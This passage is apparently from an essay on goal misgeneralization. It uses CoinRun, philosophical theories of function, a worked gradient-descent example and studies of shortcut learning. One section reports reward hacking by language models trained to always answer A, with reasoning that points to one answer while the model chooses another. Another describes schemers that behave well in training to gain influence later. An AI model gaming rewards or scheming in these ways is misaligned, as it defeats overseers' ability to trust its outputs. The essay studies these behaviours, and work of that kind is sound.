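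Papineau's remarks about human desires support this doubt. People aim for things like warmth, sex and chocolate ice cream, which have corresponded reasonably well to reproductive success, rather than for whatever is most likely to pass on their genes. Langosco and colleagues similarly explain why a trained agent might pursue a proxy by noting that humans care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible. But on Papineau's theory our desires really are for such things, because selection favoured those desires for producing these results. So running right could be the agent's goal for the same reason, even though it brought reward only by leading to coins.

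It is also unclear whether the CoinRun agent has a state that works like a desire. Papineau thinks desires vary because different results are suitable at different times, and beliefs vary because the best means to those results also vary. A person needs different states for wanting food and wanting sleep. The coin agent had the same task in every level, so no part of the network needed to track which result to pursue. Its "goal" may be only a tendency of the whole policy. Before he extended his theory to simpler animals, Papineau doubted that the states of creatures without beliefs and desires had definite contents.

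Papineau's critics point out that people want many things that they were never selected for bringing about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples include the desire for sunny weather and a man's entirely new desire to bury his broken phone under a magnolia tree. Papineau could reply that we build such desires from concepts that got their content in simpler desires. Suppose that training led an agent to seek out a decoration that always appeared beside the coin but had never helped it reach the coin. Without a reply like this, Papineau's theory implies that the decoration couldn't be the agent's goal, however persistently the agent sought it.

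### Whether training counts as selection

The other limit of the comparison is that natural selection needs a population whose members vary, with some leaving more descendants than others. Training adjusts one network, changing many of its weights slightly at each update. The network doesn't reproduce, and the algorithm doesn't keep some weights and discard others.

Garson proposed in 2011 that selection doesn't require reproduction, only that some items last longer than others because of what they do (as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For example, some connections in a brain might persist for this reason while others disappear. Reinforcement learning seems to fit this description if the items are tendencies to act, because the agent tries different actions and the tendencies that lead to more reward than expected become stronger. It fits less well if the items are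 individual weights, because the algorithm calculates how to change each weight rather than trying out alternatives.

But something can persist because of its effects without having a function. In one of Christopher Boorse's examples, a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, yet nobody thinks the leak's function is to poison people. A wider notion of selection therefore needs some restriction to explain functions, let alone goals.

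Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, follows Shea in holding that natural selection and learning from feedback both create functions. He accepts that the comparison is imperfect, since natural selection makes traits more or less common in a population, whereas learning preserves or changes features of a single system. But both depend on how the environment responds to what those features do, and both can build up complex adaptations that work in a range of circumstances. Learning mechanisms also come from evolution or design, unlike a leaking hose's tendency to persist.

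Butlin thinks that a goal requires more than this. He starts from Dretske's view that a system acts if it has learned to produce an output in response to an inner state partly because that state corresponds to something in the environment. A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets this condition, but so does AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. Its designers trained it by supervised learning, in which an algorithm uses the correct label to adjust the network's weights after each answer. AlexNet's function is to classify images, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

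For Butlin, the difference is that AlexNet's answers have no effect on which image comes next, while a reinforcement learner's actions change the situations it will face. To do well, it has to choose some actions because of what they make possible later. He illustrates this with Q-learning, which estimates how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. After an action, the algorithm adjusts its estimate in proportion to the error:

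error = reward + γ × (estimated value of the best next action) − (current estimate)

The number γ makes later rewards count for slightly less. In an invented example, a corridor has three steps to a coin worth 10, γ is 0.999, and all estimates start at zero. For simplicity, each adjustment corrects the whole error. When the agent first gets the coin, its estimate for the last step rises to 10. On the next attempt, the step before that brings no reward, but its error is 0 + 0.999 × 10 − 0, so its estimate rises to 9.99. On the third attempt, the estimate for the first step rises to about 9.98. The agent learns to move right from the start of the corridor because doing so leads to the coin. The CoinRun agent learned by a different algorithm, but its value estimate also let later rewards affect how it judged earlier actions.

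Butlin concludes that systems trained in this way have goals, and that they keep them after training stops, because learning still explains what they do. He denies that a network has a goal if it learned to copy such an agent by supervised learning, even if it behaves the same way. The value of the actions influenced only the examples that the network copied, and its learning process was not sensitive to that value. So if we added a perfect mimic to the twins, all three systems would run past the coin, but one would have the goal of touching it, one would have the goal of reaching the end, and the mimic would have no goal.

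Someone who rejects this comparison with selection could still use Millikan's theory to assign functions to trained agents. An octopus's skin pattern gets its function from mechanisms that evolved for camouflage, even if no octopus has produced that pattern before. A training algorithm might likewise pass on a function to the policy it produces. But the algorithm has its function because people designed it to increase a reward they specify, so the policy's goal would depend on what those people had in mind. That may be acceptable for a tool, but it wouldn't explain how a trained system could have goals independently of anyone else's.

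Butlin's account doesn't depend on the designers' intentions in this way, but it doesn't identify the agent's goal either. It distinguishes systems that have goals from systems that have only functions. Its standard for an agent's actions is how much they contribute to reward, and the twins' actions contributed equally in training.

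## Why does a learner follow one correlated feature more than another?

In the original CoinRun levels, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward, yet the agent learned to head for the end. Something other than the rewards must have made the difference. Researchers use the term inductive bias for whatever leads a learner to one of several solutions that fit its training equally well. It can come from the network's design, its starting weights, the way the algorithm changes those weights, or the order of the examples. The twin agents ended up identical because they shared all of these.

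Inductive bias isn't selection by success, because the solutions it chooses between were equally successful.

### A coin that counts for 1 and a wall that counts for 3

A very small learner is enough to show how this works. Suppose it estimates the value of a situation from two inputs. The coin contributes an input of 1 when it is in view, and the wall at the end of the level contributes an input of 3, perhaps because it takes up more of the screen. The learner multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

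estimate = *w*₁ × (coin input) + *w*₂ × (wall input)

In every training example the coin and the wall appear together and the correct value is 1, so any pair of weights with *w*₁ + 3*w*₂ = 1 fits perfectly. With (1, 0), only the coin contributes to the value, and with (0, ⅓), only the wall does. The pair (4, −1) also fits, because the coin adds 4 and the wall subtracts 3.

Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, changes each weight in proportion to the current error and to that weight's input. If both weights start at zero and the step size is 0.05, the error halves with each update:

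| Updates | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Value of the coin alone | Value of the wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.675 |
| In the limit | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The wall's weight grows three times as fast as the coin's because its input is three times as large. That weight is then multiplied by the larger input, so the wall contributes nine times as much as the coin to the value estimate, even though it was no better at predicting value.

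The result also depends on where the weights start. If they start at (*a*, *b*), gradient descent takes them to

(*a*, *b*) + [(1 − *a* − 3*b*) / 10] × (1, 3)

| Starting weights | Final weights | Value of the coin alone | Value of the wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| (0.2, 0) | (0.28, 0.24) | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| (0.5, 0) | (0.55, 0.15) | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

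Suppose training also includes the coin without the wall, with a correct value of 1, and the wall without the coin, with a correct value of 0. Only the weights (1, 0) fit all the examples, so the starting point no longer matters if training runs long enough. Moving some of the coins in CoinRun has a similar but less exact effect.

Most of the learners in the table end up with positive weight on both features. The learner that started from zero values the coin and the wall in a ratio of one to nine, so it would choose the wall over the coin, but a coin would still raise its estimate a little. An agent that chose its actions by such estimates might seem to have a single goal until it could reach a coin by a very short detour. Real networks are more complicated, but training on coinciding features doesn't guarantee that a network will settle on one of them.

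### Bright lights and faint tones

Psychologists have found a similar effect in animals, which they call overshadowing. If a bright light and a faint tone always come together before food, an animal may later respond strongly to the light alone and hardly at all to the tone, even though it would have learned about the tone if the light had been absent.

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule in 1972 that accounts for it. Let *V* be the strength of the association between a cue and the food. On each trial, the strength for cue *i* changes by

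Δ*V*ᵢ = αᵢ β (λ − total *V* of all the cues present)

Here αᵢ is the salience of the cue (how noticeable it is), β is a learning rate that depends on the food, and λ is the greatest total strength that the food can support. The same error updates both cues, so as the light comes to predict the food, the error shrinks and the tone gains less strength. If both cues start with zero strength, each ends up with a share of λ proportional to its salience.

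The small learner follows the same rule. Its coin and wall behave like cues with saliences of 1 and 9, the squares of their inputs, so the coin ends up with a tenth of the value and the wall with nine-tenths.

The rule also explains what psychologists call blocking. If an animal has already learned that the light predicts food before the tone is added, almost no error is left, so the animal learns little about the tone. This corresponds to starting the small learner at (0, ⅓), where the wall already explains everything and the coin never gains any weight.

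Brown and Young drew on this work to model their maze agents. Their formula for how a stage of training changes an agent's values reduces to the formula above when the two features have saliences of 1 and 3 and the target value is 1. Their agents also showed something like blocking. When the object in the second stage shared a feature with the object in the first, an agent came to value the new feature much less than if the objects had shared nothing. But a version of the model that ignored the order of the stages predicted the agents' choices almost as well, so the order probably accounts for only a small part of the differences between them.

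An animal that responds weakly to the tone may still have learned a lot about it. According to psychologist Ralph Miller's comparator hypothesis, the animal learns about both cues, and they compete only when it has to respond. The same may be true of trained agents, since the maze network sometimes ran to the corner even though it represented the cheese's position.

### Networks that can choose between cues

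These preferences are easier to study in image classifiers, because an experimenter can make several cues equally reliable and then test every combination of them. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, used pictures of simple shapes in three classes. In training, each class had its own colour, shape, size and orientation, so a network could classify every picture correctly by using any one of these cues. The test pictures combined cues from different classes, such as the colour of the first and the shape of the second, so the network's answer would show which cue it was using.

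A network that used only colour would score 100 per cent if Scimeca and colleagues marked its answers by colour, and 33.3 per cent, which is chance, if they marked them by any other cue. Three different kinds of network scored close to 100 per cent for colour. Two of them scored at chance on every other cue. The third, a convolutional network called ResNet20, also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers left colour out, size became the preferred cue. They repeated the experiments from ten random starting points and saw little variation, so the preference for colour wasn't due to particular starting weights.

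In photographs of faces, where age, gender and ethnicity were equally good cues to the right answer, the networks relied most on ethnicity and least on age. But no combination of the three that Scimeca and colleagues measured seemed to explain the networks' perfect score on pictures like the ones in training. The researchers suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled cue. An agent could do the same, and then even a careful experiment comparing the coin with the end of the level would leave out a feature the agent follows.

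They argue that networks have these preferences because many more settings of the weights lead to the favoured cues than to the others. To test this, they trained ResNet20 to use a particular cue, disturbed its weights by varying amounts and trained it again. Even after a large disturbance, a network that had used colour went back to colour. Networks that had used another cue tended to drift towards colour as the disturbance grew.

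Such a bias can appear even when features are only partly correlated. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right class, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated artificial data with two partly correlated features and made one more available by increasing its size in the input. When each feature alone indicated the right class 90 per cent of the time, deep networks relied more on the available one. They could prefer it even when it was less predictive. In one test, one feature was right 85 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent, but networks relied too heavily on the first when its input was 64 times as strong.

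Hermann and colleagues worked out how much the best possible classifier would rely on each feature, and counted a network as relying "too heavily" on a feature only when it exceeded that amount. They found that this bias grew with the number of layers in the network. In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class, a network showed a similar bias toward whichever object covered more pixels.

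Linear networks showed relatively little bias in these experiments because the two features sometimes disagreed in the training data. When that happens, the examples determine a single best pair of weights, and a linear learner can reach it whatever the size of the inputs. In the example of the coin and the wall, the features never disagreed, so infinitely many pairs of weights were equally good, and the size of the inputs affected which one the learner reached. The networks used in practice are not linear. Hermann and colleagues prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that a wide network with one hidden layer of a common nonlinear type favours the more available of two equally predictive features. A nonlinear network can therefore rely on an available feature more than its predictiveness warrants, even when some training examples separate it from the other feature.

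### When the right answer is always A

Language models complicate the question because they have already learned a great deal before fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built an equivalent of CoinRun for language models. They turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models by reinforcement learning with the right answer always at option A. The rewarded answer was always correct, but a model could reach it by solving the problem or by always choosing A. They tested the models on 135 new questions with the answers shuffled.

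Many of the smaller models had learned to choose A. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model chose A 99 per cent of the time and got 26 per cent of the answers right, about the same as guessing. The same model got 67 per cent right when Mishra and colleagues trained it on shuffled answers. The accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell from 82 to 31 per cent. But the larger Qwen2.5 models kept solving the problems, although their rewards had been just as ambiguous.

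The linear example suggests a reason. The training method compares a model's different attempts at the same question and strengthens the better ones. If a model already gets the question right every time, its attempts don't differ in correctness, so it has nothing to learn from on that score. In the same way, a linear learner that starts at (1, 0) has no error left to correct. This explanation is incomplete, because Llama could also solve most of the problems. The order of training may have helped the shortcut too. In the first stage the models gave only a letter, and for a model that needs to write out its working, "choose A" would have been much easier to learn than the maths.

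Some models used one solution in their reasoning and the other in their choice of answer. In one problem, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters correctly worked out that one juice box cost 2 dollars more than another, which was option D, but it chose A. A second language model, used as a judge, found that the reasoning supported the right answer while the choice was wrong in 66 per cent of cases. A stricter check, which only looked for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, found this in 19 per cent. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but on the stricter check it was close to zero after training with shuffled answers. The rewards depended on the chosen letter and the format, not on the reasoning, so training did not directly reward the model for choosing the answer its reasoning supported.

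The habit of choosing A could also spread. Mishra and colleagues asked the models to choose between a career of killing people and one of honest work. The 1.5-billion-parameter model chose killing in 84 per cent of 50 samples when it was option A, and never when it was option B. After 200 more training steps with shuffled answers, the model still chose killing 70 per cent of the time when it was option A. Someone who saw only the original order might easily have mistaken this habit for murderous values learned from maths training. This is only one question, though, and most of the larger models chose honest work almost every time.

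More capable learners may not settle on the right feature by themselves, even though the larger Qwen models might suggest that they will. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* discusses a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, according to which an agent that performs well robustly enough must have learned how its environment works. But the theorem takes the agent's goal as given, so an agent could know that coins cause the reward and still head for the wall.

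Designers can also add information that the examples lack. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) uses a written description of the task as an extra training signal to favour the intended rule when arithmetic examples fit several rules almost equally well. This helps only if the description distinguishes the intended rule from the others, which it may not do if the designer hasn't noticed the ambiguity.

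People aren't good at noticing when training examples fit more than one behaviour. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model that learned outdated names for birds and then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Its training examples fitted "use these old names" and "speak like someone from that time" equally well. Ye and colleagues searched automatically for datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in some unrelated way. They showed machine-learning researchers 64 of these datasets and asked them to predict a behaviour that each would cause. The researchers were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 86 per cent for a leading language model.

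These datasets don't represent ordinary training data, because the search favoured ones with surprising effects. People may do better on ordinary data. Still, the language model's result suggests that what models learn from ambiguous data follows patterns, even if most researchers can't yet see them.

### Motivations that earn the same reward

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a general model of such cases, called the behavioral selection model. It treats an AI's behaviour as produced by many cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the system that influence what it does. Motivations are one kind of cognitive pattern. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads training to reinforce it, and loses influence when training reinforces other patterns more.

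In this model, motivations that earn the same reward do equally well under selection. For the coin agent, these might include wanting the coin, wanting to reach the end and wanting reward itself. Suppose two of them start with 80 and 20 per cent of the influence over the agent's behaviour. If selection strengthens both by the same factor, the ratio stays at four to one. To predict which motivation will dominate, we therefore need to know how likely each was before selection acted on it, which Mallen and Shlegeris call the prior. A motivation might have a higher prior because it is simple, or because it resembles something the system learned from human text.

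The model explains why people can cite the same training to support very different predictions about advanced AI. A system that wants reward can earn a high reward. So can a schemer, which behaves well during training in order to gain influence later, and so can a system with a jumble of narrower drives that happen to work well together. Showing that one of these would do well in training therefore doesn't show that we will get it instead of the others.

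The model assumes that we can divide a system into patterns, and that selection affects them mainly through the behaviour they produce. Both assumptions are questionable for gradient descent, which adjusts individual weights and doesn't choose between whole motivations. In the linear example, a learner that starts at (0.2, 0) values only the coin at first, but ends up giving the wall 0.72 of the value and the coin 0.28, even though the wall predicts value no better than the coin. If we took its starting preferences as the prior and assumed that equal success preserves them, we would wrongly predict that the learner ends up valuing the coin more than the wall.

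The model would give the right answer here if its prior included how quickly training builds up each pattern, but most of the prediction would then come from the prior, which the model doesn't supply. We can use the model to work out which motivations are still possible given the reward. This is useful, especially where the intended motivation earns less reward than an unintended one, but it doesn't explain why a learner follows one feature more than another when the rewards are exactly equal.

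It is also hard to know when rewards are exactly equal. An agent that wants reward might spend time working out how the reward works, while one that just runs right doesn't need to. Over a long training run, even a small difference in speed could matter. Exact ties like the one in CoinRun are probably rare outside deliberately simple games.

### Does the simpler goal win?

The most popular guess about the prior is that learners prefer simple goals. The 2022 online post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* applies this to CoinRun, and suggests that the agent learned "go to the end of the level" rather than "pick up the coin and go to the end" because the first goal takes fewer parameters to encode. If a goal fixes fewer parameters, more settings of the remaining ones will produce it, so training should be more likely to find one of them. In a space with three parameters, fixing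 one leaves a plane of solutions, while fixing two leaves a line.

"Pick up the coin" also fits the training levels, and it isn't obviously more complicated than "go to the end". A person might find it simpler because it names a visible object, but moving right whatever is on the screen might be simpler for a convolutional network. If we decide which goal was simpler after we see which one the agent learned, then "the simpler goal wins" is true of every possible result, so it can't predict which goal an agent will learn.

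Counting solutions doesn't always give the right answer either. In the linear example, exactly one pair of weights values only the coin and one values only the wall, so the count favours neither. Gradient descent from zero still gives most of the value to the wall, because the wall's weight grows faster. A commenter on the post similarly suggests that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than the number of solutions. The post presents its idea as a guess that its authors had no time to test.

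To make a real prediction, we need to measure simplicity without looking at what the learner prefers. Scimeca and colleagues did this for their pictures. They trained networks of different sizes to recognise one cue at a time, and recorded how many parameters a network needed to learn it almost perfectly:

| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | about 1,200 |
| Size | about 4,600 |
| Shape | about 17,600 |
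| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

This matches the order in which ResNet20 preferred the cues when all of them worked. The match is good evidence for a preference for simplicity, since the measurements could have come out differently. It isn't perfect, though. When Scimeca and colleagues disturbed the weights, networks retained shape more firmly than size, although shape needed almost four times as many parameters.

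A ranking of features from one set of pictures may not apply to another. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent went by colour, while Brown and Young's agents mostly went by shape. If colour were always the simpler feature and the simpler feature always won, Brown and Young's agents would have gone by colour too. The simplicity of a feature such as "the coin" or "the end of the level" therefore has to be measured for a particular kind of network and a particular set of inputs.

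Availability can also be hard to measure separately from reliability. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut increased when it agreed with the correct label more often. A high score may therefore partly reflect how reliable a feature is, not just how easy it is to extract. The measure could also miss a shortcut if the network learned another one first.

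Brown and Young's model avoids the circularity in a different way. It estimates the salience of each feature from some agents' choices and uses those estimates to predict the choices of others. The model doesn't explain why a feature is salient, but its predictions are testable because the other agents' choices could contradict them.

A fair test in CoinRun would start with two sets of levels, each with only one feature that predicts reward. In one set, the coin's position would vary and the agent would be rewarded for reaching it. In the other, there would be no coins and the agent would be rewarded for reaching the end. Researchers could record how large a network each task needs and how quickly the agent learns it. They could then predict how a new agent, trained with the coin always at the end, would divide its behaviour between the two goals. If reaching the end were the harder task,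 the original agent's run past the coin would be evidence against the idea that agents learn the simpler goal.
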